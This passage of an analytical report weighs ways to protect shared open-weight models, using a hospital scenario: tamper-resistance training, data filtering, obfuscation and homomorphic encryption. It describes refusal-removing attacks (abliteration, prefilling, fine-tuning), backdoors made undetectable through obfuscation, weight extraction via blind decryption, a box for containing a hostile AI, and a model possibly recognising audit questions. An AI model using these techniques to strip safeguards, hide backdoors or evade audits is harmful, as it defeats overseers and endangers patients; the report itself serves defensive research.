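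All such methods may share a weakness. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training by making the model larger, and that the required increase in size grows only linearly. The result covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, including the researchers' own. Nguyen and colleagues read it as a limit on defences that rely on curvature alone and consider it consistent with their analysis. Since BECON also works by slowing the attacker, the hospital's developer would need evidence that the limit does not apply to its flattened landscape before relying on BECON.

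### Tampering without retraining

These defences assume that an attacker will retrain the model. But a model trained on a large part of the internet already contains a lot of harmful information, and its refusals only keep that information out of its answers. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav tested two well-known attacks that involve no training. Abliteration edits the weights to suppress the internal activity associated with refusing. Prefilling supplies the opening words of a compliant answer.

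They tried both attacks on TAR and on SEAM, a "self-destructive" safeguard designed so that harmful fine-tuning also ruins the model's general ability. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded against a Llama model with 8 billion weights on three benchmarks, before and after abliteration.

| Model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added safeguard | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
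| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM offered almost no protection. TAR held up better, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper also reports 77% for TAR on HarmBench in what it describes as the same search. Prefilling alone had a modest effect on models of this size.

The scoring favours the attacker because it counts a request as a success if any of 96 versions of the attack worked on it, while a real attacker would have to recognise which version had worked. But ten versions chosen in advance using separate requests achieved, on average, 85% of the success rate of all 96. Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence that includes abliteration in the safety training. It lowered the success rates of abliteration, prefilling and the two combined by only 10% to 20%.

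*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, found the same problem in three other models: a small model trained for safety from the start, a Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard, and Qwen3.5-9B. Combining malicious instructions with prefilling substantially increased harmful answers, as did interfering with the internal activity behind refusals. The paper argues that developers should test for tampering through prompts, internal activity and weights before releasing a model, since resistance to fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance.

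An employee might therefore be able to misuse the hospital's model without harmful training examples or the computing power to train on them. Tamper-proofing that protects a model's refusals has to withstand every method of extracting the information the model still contains.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that a model never learns it and can't reveal it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might concern biological threats, and in one version a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents. The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% as much computing power as training, and the models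 trained on the filtered data showed no loss of general knowledge on standard tests.

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly weakened the added safeguards but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

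Even 10,000 steps is a small obstacle in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to obtain. The dataset they used contains only a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, yet it belongs to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to produce, including its tests.

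AI assistance may reduce these costs. An undated forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that once a bad actor has a model that can do the engineering, tamper resistance mainly makes the work more expensive. AI might also help collect training material, although the filtering experiments didn't test this.

A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. A safeguard called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal activity on harmful text, blocked this until an attacker also fine-tuned the model. No defence in the study withstood the two attacks together.

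Filtering also seems to work for detailed knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a model needs no precise facts to be rude or compliant, whereas technical knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues add that filtering did not work in one test on OpenAI's gpt-oss, so the details of the method may matter a lot.

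The main experiments covered one subject, used models much smaller than the one the European hospital runs, and measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions. The hospital's developer couldn't assume the same result for a large clinical model that must know a lot about infectious disease.

The UK AI Security Institute nevertheless ranks training-data curation and full-access audits as the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models. It calls the ranking its researchers' best guess and says that no current method offers hard guarantees. The institute also helped run the filtering study that its assessment partly relies on. Still, the outside tests of TAR and similar methods support its low opinion of safeguards added by fine-tuning.

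### What a failed fine-tuning test means

The hospital network could still run scanners and probes on a model with any of these defences, but some of the results might be harder to interpret. TAR's initial safeguard pushes the model's internal activity on dangerous text towards random noise, so a probe for knowledge of that subject might find only noise. This is an inference, since the TAR experiments didn't include such probes.

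Fine-tuning loses more of its value as an audit tool. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier papers which argue that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that it lacks the harmful ability altogether. The argument is sound for an ordinary model, but if a model has been trained to resist fine-tuning, failure to bring out the ability this way may mean either that it is absent or that it is present but hard to recover.

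Suppose an auditor thinks these two possibilities equally likely, and that fine-tuning would bring out a hidden ability 95% of the time. If it brings out nothing, the probability that the ability is absent rises to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95%.

If a lock reduced the success rate on hidden abilities from 95% to 20%, the same failed test would give

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56%,

so the auditor would have learned very little.

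There is evidence that safeguards often block harmful abilities without removing them. Kuo and colleagues conclude from their attacks that current safeguards leave the harmful knowledge in place. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies suggesting that many "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget, often hide knowledge that fine-tuning can recover.

An auditor could try two checks to tell whether an ability is absent from a model or present but guarded, though both are inferred from the experiments and are not established audit methods. The first is to use different kinds of attack, since an ability that stays hidden during fine-tuning may appear after abliteration. The second is to test whether the model learns the subject about as quickly as a model known to lack that knowledge, such as the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues have released.

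TAR's guard may even be easy to detect. During one attack on the biology version, the model's average error on the attacker's text stayed above 7 for all 1,000 steps, which is about as bad as guessing at random among e⁷ ≈ 1,100 tokens. A model that merely knew no biology would still predict the ordinary words in a biology paper much better. A less crude guard might be harder to detect.

The developer could also let an auditor fine-tune a copy saved before the resistance training. That would restore the test, but the parties would need something other than matching hashes to link the audited copy to the locked model. The auditor would also have to protect the unlocked copy, which a thief would want most.

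The ambiguity matters less if the hospital network only wants to know how easily a thief could restore the ability. A failed attack then shows only that this attack, at this budget, wasn't enough. A stronger one might succeed, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that tests like theirs can only give a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour.

Few developers publish even that much. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public disclosures that developers of open-weight models had thoroughly tested them with the safeguards removed. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it under hostile fine-tuning before release.

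### Repair and adaptation

Tamper protection that blocked all fine-tuning would be a drawback for the hospital network, which may want to adapt the model to its own records. Published tests suggest that protected models can still be fine-tuned for harmless purposes. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned their biology-restricted model on economics texts, and its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its score on the restricted biology questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* also reports that models protected by PATCHER remain useful for later fine-tuning.

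A hospital's records are closer to dangerous biology than economics is. When TAR resisted an attack, the model also lost accuracy on other subjects. Tamirisa and colleagues regard this as the attacker's problem, but they acknowledge that well-meaning users would have to keep the restricted subject out of their own training data to avoid the same damage. That might be hard for the hospital network if its records included laboratory reports on dangerous infections. SEAM could cause similar trouble, since it is designed to link harmful training to a general loss of ability.

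Filtering does not create this problem. If the model lacked some specialised knowledge about a pathogen, the network's doctors could put a reference text in the prompt, and the model could use it. That ability is a weakness when a malicious user has the weights, but it would be useful in a clinic.

These adaptation experiments didn't test whether retraining can repair a backdoor, which is different from teaching a new skill. Nothing in TAR's formula requires the protected behaviour to be good. In principle, a dishonest developer could use similar training to protect a backdoor from the fine-tuning that might otherwise remove it, and the network could mistake the result for a strong safeguard. Today's protections are weak enough that the network's engineers could probably overcome one by retraining the model if they had to, just as a thief can retrain it to remove refusals.

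## Obfuscated models

The clinical developer could use obfuscation to make the weights unreadable while the model still runs, instead of making readable weights hard to change. Ordinary encryption also makes a file unreadable, but the hospital network would need a key to run an encrypted model, and the key would expose the weights. An obfuscated model needs no key. A doctor would type a normal question and get a normal answer. *Obfuscation* (Buterin, 2026) describes this as "hiding the code, not the data".

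Software companies have long scrambled their programs, often to stop customers from modifying games, but people regularly unscramble them. Cryptographers want a scrambling method they can prove secure. The survey *Indistinguishability obfuscation* traces this goal back at least to the 1976 paper that introduced public-key cryptography.

### The ideal version

Ideally, someone with the code of an obfuscated program could learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. Cryptographers call such a program a virtual black box. If the shared model were obfuscated this way, the hospital network would have every number in the file but could learn no more from them than it could through a chat window.

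In 2001, Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for all programs. Their proof uses the fact that anyone who has a program's code can give it to another program as input. In a simplified version, two programs share two secret random 128-bit numbers, a and b.

- Program C returns b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise.
- Program D takes another program as its input and runs it on a. It returns 1 if the result is b, and 0 otherwise.

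Someone with obfuscated copies of C and D can feed the copy of C into D and get 1. Given a program that always returns 0, D would return 0 instead, so the copies make it easy to tell C from such a program. Someone who can only submit inputs would have to guess a, and a trillion guesses would succeed with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. The copies therefore reveal something that queries don't, however well they are scrambled.

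The full proof merges C and D into one program. It rules out a universal obfuscator, but it doesn't show that every program leaks information. C and D are also very unlike a language model. A developer could still hope that its own model was safe, but it would have no general theorem to rely on.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, usually shortened to iO. The definition treats programs as circuits, which are networks of simple AND, OR and NOT gates. As Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, state it, the obfuscated circuit iO(C) must give the same output as C on every input. It must also meet a second condition. Suppose that C₀ and C₁ have the same size, the same input and output lengths, and the same output for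 every input. Then for every efficient examiner A,

|P(A(iO(C₀)) = 1) − P(A(iO(C₁)) = 1)| ≤ negl(λ).

The security parameter λ, usually 100 or 120, sets how hard the scheme is to break. The bound negl(λ) shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of λ.

For example, each of these two programs flags a patient when exactly one of two tests, a and b, is positive:

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

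(a OR b) AND (NOT a OR NOT b)

Both have five gates and give the same answer in all four possible cases. An examiner given an obfuscated copy of one of them, chosen at random, would do almost no better than a coin toss at guessing which it was.

For programs this small, iO requires no cryptography. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard for Low-T-Depth Quantum Circuits* (2025) describes a method from the 2001 paper that checks all circuits of a given size in a fixed order and outputs the first one that computes the right function. Both programs above would produce the same circuit, so the output wouldn't reveal which one was obfuscated. But the number of candidate circuits grows exponentially with program size, so the search quickly becomes infeasible.

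The definition guarantees the secrecy of the weights only if some other program of the same size could produce the same outputs as the model without revealing the weights. In that case, the obfuscated model doesn't reveal them either, because the two programs would look alike after obfuscation.

### The 2021 construction and its cost

For twenty years nobody knew whether efficient iO was possible under assumptions that cryptographers trusted. Jain, Lin and Sahai published the first such construction in 2021. It relies on four hardness assumptions:

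1. Learning with errors: it is hard to recover a secret from many equations that each contain a small error.
2. Learning parity with noise: it is also hard when most of the equations are exact but a few are completely wrong.
3. Simple random-number generators exist in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits.
4. A certain problem is hard on elliptic curves that have an extra operation called a pairing.

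Later constructions need fewer assumptions. One by Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan uses only pairings and variants of learning parity with noise (Suegami, 2025, *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*).

A large quantum computer would break these constructions, as Cini, Lai and Woo point out in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (2025). Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) note that the lattice-based alternatives all rely on new assumptions, many of which researchers have already broken. These weaknesses would matter to a developer who releases an obfuscated model, because a thief could keep a copy until an attack became available.

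The larger obstacle is running time, which Vitalik puts somewhere above λ¹⁰ for the most rigorous schemes. With λ = 100, λ¹⁰ is 10²⁰ steps, or about 3,000 years at a billion steps per second. His full estimate in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) is longer than the lifetime of the universe.

One reason is that these schemes repeat an expensive encryption step for every bit of the input. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) replaces this step with matrix multiplications. According to estimates in the June 2026 revision, these are at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster than the old step and take less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total running time. If both figures are close to the true values, the old step took roughly 300 times as long as everything else, so replacing it would make the whole computation only hundreds of times faster. The rest of the computation is still so slow that Vitalik calls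 the scheme infeasible today. The scheme's security also depends on newer assumptions.

Working code is further behind. In July 2025, Suegami reported that the team's implementation hid a single key instead of a whole program, and that its settings might rest on overly optimistic security assumptions. PSE's *Machina iO*, the project's roadmap for 2026, sets a third-quarter goal of obfuscating a program with at least 64 input bits, which it describes as the first practical iO "beyond lookup-table scale". A developer can hide a program with 20 input bits by publishing a table of its roughly one million answers, but a table for 64 bits would have about 18 billion billion rows.

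A language model is far larger than that goal. A token from a vocabulary of 49,152 takes 16 bits, so 64 bits would hold only four tokens, while a patient record of 1,000 tokens would need 16,000 bits. Even at only 100 gates per weight, a circuit for the European hospital's Qwen model would have more than 20 trillion gates. Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, considered obfuscating much smaller programs. In the best scheme they cite, the obfuscated program's size grows only slightly faster than the original's, but they found the overhead too large and left their programs unobfuscated.

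Some researchers are trying local mixing, a method with no proof of security. As Vitalik (2026) explains in *Obfuscation (Part III)*, the method first converts a program into a circuit that can run backwards as well as forwards. It then adds junk gates and repeatedly replaces small groups of gates with different ones that do the same thing. An adder for two-bit numbers grows from 8 gates to 16 before the mixing begins. The designers of local mixing, like those of hash functions, hope their method will earn trust by surviving attacks. Vitalik calls this approach a "wild and risky bet", given how many similar attempts have failed.

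In a comment on Schneier's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020), the cryptographer Chris Peikert pointed out that homomorphic encryption had become many orders of magnitude faster in about a decade, and he expected a similar speedup for obfuscation. Vitalik hopes for schemes that take a day on a powerful graphics processor. That would be fast enough for many small programs, but too slow for a clinical model that has to produce hundreds of tokens per answer.

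### What a developer would gain

If obfuscation became efficient enough, the developer could keep the model's internals confidential without having to run the model for customers. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that companies could distribute obfuscated models and let customers supply the computing power.

Obfuscation should also make the weights much harder to tamper with. Fine-tuning and abliteration both require finding useful changes to the weights, and a thief with a scrambled circuit would have little idea what any change would do. In principle, the developer could add filters for questions and answers before obfuscating the whole program, so the thief would have to find the filters before switching them off.

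However, the definition of iO doesn't rule out useful changes. If a program gives yes-or-no answers, anyone can reverse them by adding a NOT gate at the end. The hospital network could put its own instructions before every question, rewrite the answers, or add layers that process the model's output. A thief could make harmful changes in the same way. If the program returned a score for each possible next token, the thief could combine these scores with those of a small model trained to comply with harmful requests. Even if it returned only text, the thief could train another model on its answers.

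The developer wouldn't gain ongoing control over the model either. Vitalik notes that an obfuscated program can't prevent people from copying it, so it can't reliably track past events. For instance, the model couldn't lock itself after ten suspicious requests, because a thief could start again with a fresh copy. The thief could try millions of jailbreaks this way without anyone noticing.

### What a recipient could still test

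The hospital network could run only black-box tests. It could replay old patient records, try many varied prompts and measure the error rate, but it could not fine-tune the model, probe its internal activity or compare its weights with a base model's. It could still use the query-only wrappers that neutralise some backdoors, where they suit the task.

Preventing misuse could weaken even the black-box tests. To stop prefilling, a developer could fix the prompt format inside the obfuscated program, so that users controlled only the text of their own message. An auditor then could not give the model raw text to continue, which was the most successful technique in *AuditBench*.

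### A backdoored twin

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that obfuscating a model can prevent its recipient from detecting a backdoor, even with full access to the file. In their example, a bank hires a consultancy to build a model that assesses loan applications. The consultancy could plant a backdoor and sell guaranteed approvals, telling each customer which small details of an application to change. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds nothing wrong, so it asks for the architecture and all the weights.

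An honest consultancy in this scenario trains a neural network by any method, converts it into a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a neural network. Rounding makes the final network only approximately equal to the original, but the consultancy can make the error as small as it likes by using more bits. A dishonest consultancy's procedure differs in one step, just before obfuscation.

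If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, then every honest process that ends in obfuscation has a backdoored counterpart. Even by reading every weight, no efficient examiner can tell the two resulting models apart with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had previously proved a comparable white-box result only for special networks with one hidden layer.

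The definition of iO doesn't cover the clean and backdoored programs directly, because they give different answers to triggered inputs. The proof therefore uses a decoy, a program that contains the malicious behaviour but has no trigger that could activate it. The decoy computes the same function as the clean program, so the two look alike after obfuscation. The decoy and the backdoored program differ only in whether a working trigger exists, and one-way functions make it possible to hide that difference. An examiner's advantage is therefore at most

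ε₁ + ε₂,

where ε₁ is the best possible advantage in telling the clean program from the decoy, and ε₂ is the best in telling the decoy from the backdoored program. Both are negligible.

For classifiers such as the bank's, the backdoor is also hard to copy. Someone who saw many altered applications still couldn't produce a new one that worked. Kalavasis and colleagues did not prove this for language models. Their theorem for language models assumes a way to hide a secret message in ordinary-looking text, but they did not build one. They describe all their constructions as purely theoretical.

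This theorem is the sharpest formal version of the conflict between locking and checking, because the same property protects the developer and hides the backdoor. Weights trained to resist fine-tuning are still readable, so a better scanner might find something in them. With iO, an examiner could find this backdoor only by breaking either the obfuscation or the one-way function. Weakening the obfuscation would help the examiner but also weaken the developer's lock.

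A virtual black box would make the link even more direct, because Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already proved that queries can't detect some backdoors. Kalavasis and colleagues showed that the weaker, achievable kind of obfuscation is enough to hide backdoors.

The main practical objection is that nobody releases models this way. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* adds that even the honest model in the theorem has to contain obfuscated circuits, which makes it more contrived than an ordinary neural network. The hospital network could therefore avoid the theorem by refusing any obfuscated model, but the developer could then no longer use obfuscation to prevent tampering. The objection limits how far the theorem applies today, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between tamper-proofing and auditing.

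Kalavasis and colleagues reply that companies have good reasons to obfuscate, and compare the practice to Microsoft distributing Office without its source code. The comparison supports their claim about motive more than it supports the theorem, because compiled software is hard to read but comes with no proof that a determined examiner will fail to understand it.

A recipient can also filter the model's inputs. Kalavasis and colleagues acknowledge that adding noise to a classifier's input, or having another language model correct typing errors in a prompt, could disable the triggers they describe, but they expect that attackers could adapt to any particular filter. The hospital network would have to choose its filter without knowing what trigger it needed to disable, and a filter that changed a drug name or dosage could harm a patient.

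Another possible restriction is a limit on program size. The definition of iO covers only programs of equal size, so an honest developer would have to pad its program to match the backdoored twin. A language model's twin contains a second, malicious model, so the padding might be as large as the original. If the expected size of the clean model were known, the network could reject that much padding. This would limit how elaborate a hidden behaviour could be, but would not rule out a small one.

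### Inspection before obfuscation

The developer could let an inspector examine the readable model first, then obfuscate it and have the inspector sign a hash of the result. The hospital network would never see the weights, but it could check its file against the signed hash. The theorem doesn't apply to this arrangement because it assumes that the examiner sees only the obfuscated version.

The network would have to trust that the inspector was competent and honest. An inspector with open weights can still miss a sleeper agent, and might work for a rival or take money from the developer. The developer would also have to trust the inspector not to leak the weights. Appointing several inspectors would make it harder to bribe or fool all of them, but would expose the weights to more people.

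The inspector must also be sure that the developer obfuscates exactly the program the inspector examined. In the theorem, a single extra step between training and obfuscation plants the backdoor, so an inspector who stops watching before obfuscation could certify the wrong file.

One solution is for the inspector to repeat the obfuscation independently and compare the two results, much as Liu and Tsai rebuilt compressed models from their sources. An obfuscator uses random numbers, but with the same program, software and random numbers it should produce the same file. Repeating the obfuscation would double an already enormous amount of computation. The inspector would also have to check the obfuscation software, since a corrupted version could add the backdoor.

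The random numbers must also be kept secret, because iO's guarantee holds only against examiners who don't know them. Anyone who kept a copy might be able to learn more about the model than the developer intended. Instead of showing the random numbers to the inspector, the developer could supply a zero-knowledge proof that it had obfuscated the inspected model correctly. The inspector would then not need to repeat the obfuscation, but the proof would require a lot of additional computation.

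Even a perfect certificate would record only what the inspector could find at the time. Microsoft's scanner for sleeper agents appeared in February 2026, and a hospital that had received open weights a year earlier could have run it on them immediately. A hospital with an obfuscated model could do this only if someone had kept the readable version. It would also need that person's help if doctors noticed odd drug recommendations and wanted to know whether the model had caused them. The developer and the network could agree in advance that the inspector would store the readable weights, but the developer would then have to rely on the inspector's security for as long as the hospitals used the model.

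## Models run under homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption, like obfuscation, could let the hospital network run a model whose weights it can't read. An obfuscated model gives readable answers to anyone who has a copy, but under homomorphic encryption the answers would be encrypted too. Whoever held the key would have to decrypt them, and could stop doing so at any time. Homomorphic encryption is much closer to practical use than obfuscation. Researchers have used it to run language models with 8 billion weights, although in those experiments it hid the user's questions, not the weights.

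### One encrypted neuron

If someone doubles a number encrypted with an ordinary cipher such as AES and then decrypts it, the result is gibberish, as Schneier explains in *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough*. With a homomorphic scheme, the result is double the original number. *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* (Gentry, 2010) describes a scheme that lets someone without the key run any computation on encrypted data.

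An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products. With weights (3, −2) and input (2, 1), it computes 3 × 2 + (−2) × 1 = 4. A toy scheme shows how the hospital network could do this without seeing the weights. The developer's secret key is 123, and all numbers wrap round to zero at 1,000. To encrypt a number m, the developer picks a random number a and a small error e, and publishes the pair (a, b), where

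b = 123a + 20m + e.

With a = 417 and e = 2, the weight 3 becomes (417, 353). With a = 58 and e = −1, the weight −2 becomes (58, 93). The network multiplies these pairs by its inputs and adds them:

2 × (417, 353) + 1 × (58, 93) = (892, 799).

To decrypt the result, the developer subtracts 123 × 892 from 799, which leaves 83 after wrapping round. Dividing by 20 and rounding gives 4. The network has computed the right answer in a form that can't be read without the key. Anyone could guess a key this short, so real schemes use keys made of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

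### Noise and non-linear steps

The 83 in the example should have been 80. Each encrypted weight contained a small error, and the calculation combined these errors into a total of 3. With an error above 10, the result would have rounded to the wrong answer. This error, called noise, grows faster when encrypted numbers are multiplied than when they are added, and a language model needs many multiplications in a row.

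Most systems that run neural networks under homomorphic encryption use a scheme called CKKS, which does approximate arithmetic on thousands of numbers packed into one ciphertext (an encrypted value). *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) explains that each CKKS ciphertext allows only a limited number of successive multiplications. When that limit is reached, a procedure called bootstrapping makes more multiplications possible. Bootstrapping often takes up most of the running time.

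CKKS can only add, multiply and shift numbers, but a language model also needs non-linear steps such as exponentials and division. Programmers have to approximate these with additions and multiplications. One method replaces eˣ with

(1 + x/128)¹²⁸,

which takes seven squarings. For x = 1 it gives 2.708 instead of 2.718. Every squaring uses up part of the budget, and a more accurate approximation needs more of them.

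Another scheme, TFHE, can compute any function by looking up its values in a table, but it handles one number at a time, and a table of 2,048 entries gives only about 11 bits of precision. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines CKKS and TFHE. In its tests, softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions, took 44.1 seconds on 1,024 scores with CKKS alone, 57.9 seconds with TFHE handling all the non-linear parts, and 22.2 seconds with TFHE handling only the division.

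### Who holds the key

When the user holds the decryption key, the developer still has a readable copy of the model. *Crypto-Nets* (Xie, Bilenko and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a hospital that wants a cloud service to predict whether a patient will be readmitted but isn't allowed to share the patient's file. The hospital encrypts the file, the service runs its model on the encrypted data, and only the hospital can decrypt the prediction. Recent systems for language models work the same way. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the server holds readable weights and the user holds the key. *FHEON* (2025), a framework for building such systems, could be extended to encrypt the weights too, but its designers didn't pursue this.

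If the developer holds the key, it can encrypt the weights and give them to the recipient. *Security for Distributed Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proposed distributing encrypted networks to untrusted parties this way. The recipient can run such a model on its own data but must send every output back for decryption. In *slytHErin* (2023), the developer decrypts outputs without learning what they are. The recipient can hide an output by adding a secret random number before sending it. For example, the hospital network could add 30 to its encrypted 4, receive 34 from the developer, and subtract 30.

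The parties can also split the key. In the toy scheme, the developer could hold 50 and the network 73, which sum to 123. Each multiplies 892 by its own share, and the two results add up to the number needed for decryption. In a real scheme, each party also adds noise so that its result doesn't reveal its share. The key could instead have three shares, one held by an auditor, with any two enough to decrypt. The auditor and the network could then keep the model running for the hospitals if the developer went bankrupt, but they could also decrypt the weights without the developer's consent.

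| Who holds the key | Does the recipient get a copy of the model? | Who can stop its use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user | No, the developer runs it | The developer |
| The developer | Yes, but the copy is useless without the developer's help | The developer |
| Several parties, each with a share | Yes, but the copy is useless unless enough of them cooperate | Any party whose share is needed |

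So an encrypted hand-over keeps the model confidential and gives the developer continuing control over it. A thief who stole the encrypted files could not use them without access to decryption. But the hospitals would need a connection to the key holders and would depend on them for every answer.

### A box for an untrusted AI

Encrypted models first attracted attention in AI safety as a way to protect people from a model. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano (2010) proposed running a possibly hostile, superintelligent AI under homomorphic encryption, on a computer isolated from the key. The AI would produce an encrypted answer, and the operators would then delete the AI. A simple program, called the arbiter, would test the encrypted answer. The operators would decrypt a single bit showing whether the answer had passed, and would use the answer only if it had.

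The argument for the box's security is a proof by contradiction. If the running AI could detectably affect the outside world, an observer could use that effect to tell the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption.

Christiano's main example was an AI that designs a second, provably friendly AI. One commenter thought people were very unlikely to learn to verify a finished AI from a hostile source before they could build a friendly one themselves. Christiano agreed that the test, not the box, was the weak point, and suggested using the box for problems whose answers a program can check. He responded to the worry that the AI might corrupt the arbiter by saying that the arbiter could be simple enough for people to prove how it would behave.

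Another commenter pointed out that curious operators who had the key could decrypt a rejected answer. The post suggests destroying the key, but revealing an approved answer would then require another cryptographic tool. It also concedes that the encryption schemes of 2010 were very inefficient. People have continued to work on the idea, and in December 2023 *planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* announced a plan to build such a box.

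The hospital network could use an arbiter to release only answers in an approved format, which would stop a model from sending out hidden messages in an unusual form. The arbiter wouldn't stop a backdoored model from recommending the wrong manufacturer's drug, because that answer would look like any other recommendation. The network would still need a way to test for bad advice, and Christiano's critics raised the same problem about friendliness.

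### Hidden weights that anyone can change

Homomorphic encryption hides a model but does not protect it from change. In the toy scheme, the network can add 5 to its encrypted 4 by adding 5 × 20 = 100 to the second number of the pair. The result, (892, 899), decrypts to 9. This requires no key, and the developer can't tell from the ciphertext that the number was changed. The problem is unavoidable because a scheme that allows computation on encrypted numbers also allows computations the developer didn't intend.

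The weights can also be altered while they are encrypted. The network could add to a weight, replace a layer or attach extra layers of its own. Fine-tuning is also a series of calculations, so in principle an employee could fine-tune away the model's refusals without ever reading a weight. If the developer then decrypted the outputs without seeing them, it would be helping the employee use the altered model.

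Blind decryption could also reveal the model's weights. A dishonest network could add its random number to an encrypted weight and send that instead of an output. The developer would decrypt it without knowing it was a weight. A CKKS ciphertext of the size used in recent systems holds 32,768 numbers, so about 244,000 decryptions would reveal all the weights of a model with 8 billion. If each token of an answer needed one decryption, the European hospital's 14,910 conversations would have been enough at an average of 17 tokens each.

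Published systems usually assume that such cheating does not happen. They treat both parties as "honest but curious", meaning that each follows the agreed procedure but may try to learn more than it should. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) states that this encryption provides confidentiality but does not by itself guarantee the integrity of the computation. This gap can also hurt the recipient, because a developer that runs the model could secretly substitute a cheaper or backdoored one.

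To protect integrity, the key holder would have to refuse to decrypt anything without evidence of where it came from. The encrypted weights would need a signature, and the network would also have to prove that it had run the agreed computation on those signed weights, which it could do with a zero-knowledge proof. Alternatively, the computation could run in a secure enclave.

Random spot checks would be a simpler but weaker safeguard. Homomorphic operations are exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so a second computer running the same software on the same encrypted weights and inputs should produce an identical ciphertext. An auditor could repeat one computation in a hundred and compare the results. This would probably catch a network that altered its model for every question, but it could easily miss one that did so only a few times.

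### What an auditor could test

An auditor could run agreed tests on an encrypted model. For example, the auditor could ask it 10,000 clinical questions, count the errors under encryption, and have the key holder decrypt only the total, which is all the developer would reveal. The auditor could also encrypt the questions to keep them secret.

When the developer runs the model, encrypting the questions also makes it harder to cheat an audit by switching to a safer model, because the server can't distinguish a test question from a real patient's record by its content. The developer might still guess from the timing or the sender. The model itself could also detect a test, because it processes the question's meaning even though the developer can't read it.

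Unrestricted inspection is harder to allow. Every white-box tool is a computation, so an auditor could in principle run probes, follow gradients and fine-tune a copy under encryption. But the key holder would have to decrypt each result before the auditor could read it and decide what to try next. If the key holder decrypted whatever the auditor asked for, the auditor could extract the weights. If it decrypted only the results of tests approved in advance, the auditor couldn't follow up an unexpected clue. The teams that found the hidden objective in the auditing game were not limited to tests approved in advance.

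Encryption has one advantage over obfuscation for an auditor, since the key holders can reverse it. If doctors noticed strange drug recommendations, the developer and an auditor with a share of the key could decrypt the exact weights in use and examine them with the latest scanners. They could also compare those weights with a version the auditor had inspected before encryption. The network would need this right in its contract, because a developer that held the whole key could refuse.

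### Speed and size

Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 20 systems that run language models under CKKS, the largest with 8 billion weights. They found that encrypted models run roughly 10,000 times slower than ordinary ones. At that rate, an answer that normally takes one second would take almost three hours. Only a fifth of the systems ran a standard, unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted.

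Models run under encryption are rapidly getting faster. A 2025 system called THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, a small language model, on one graphics processor. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut this to 24.6 seconds on the same type of processor. It also processed a prompt of 128 encrypted tokens with Llama 3 8B in 85.3 seconds on one processor and 21.6 seconds on eight. For the same model, Fan and colleagues reported 366.4 seconds on one processor, and Jayashankar and colleagues reported 43 seconds on several.

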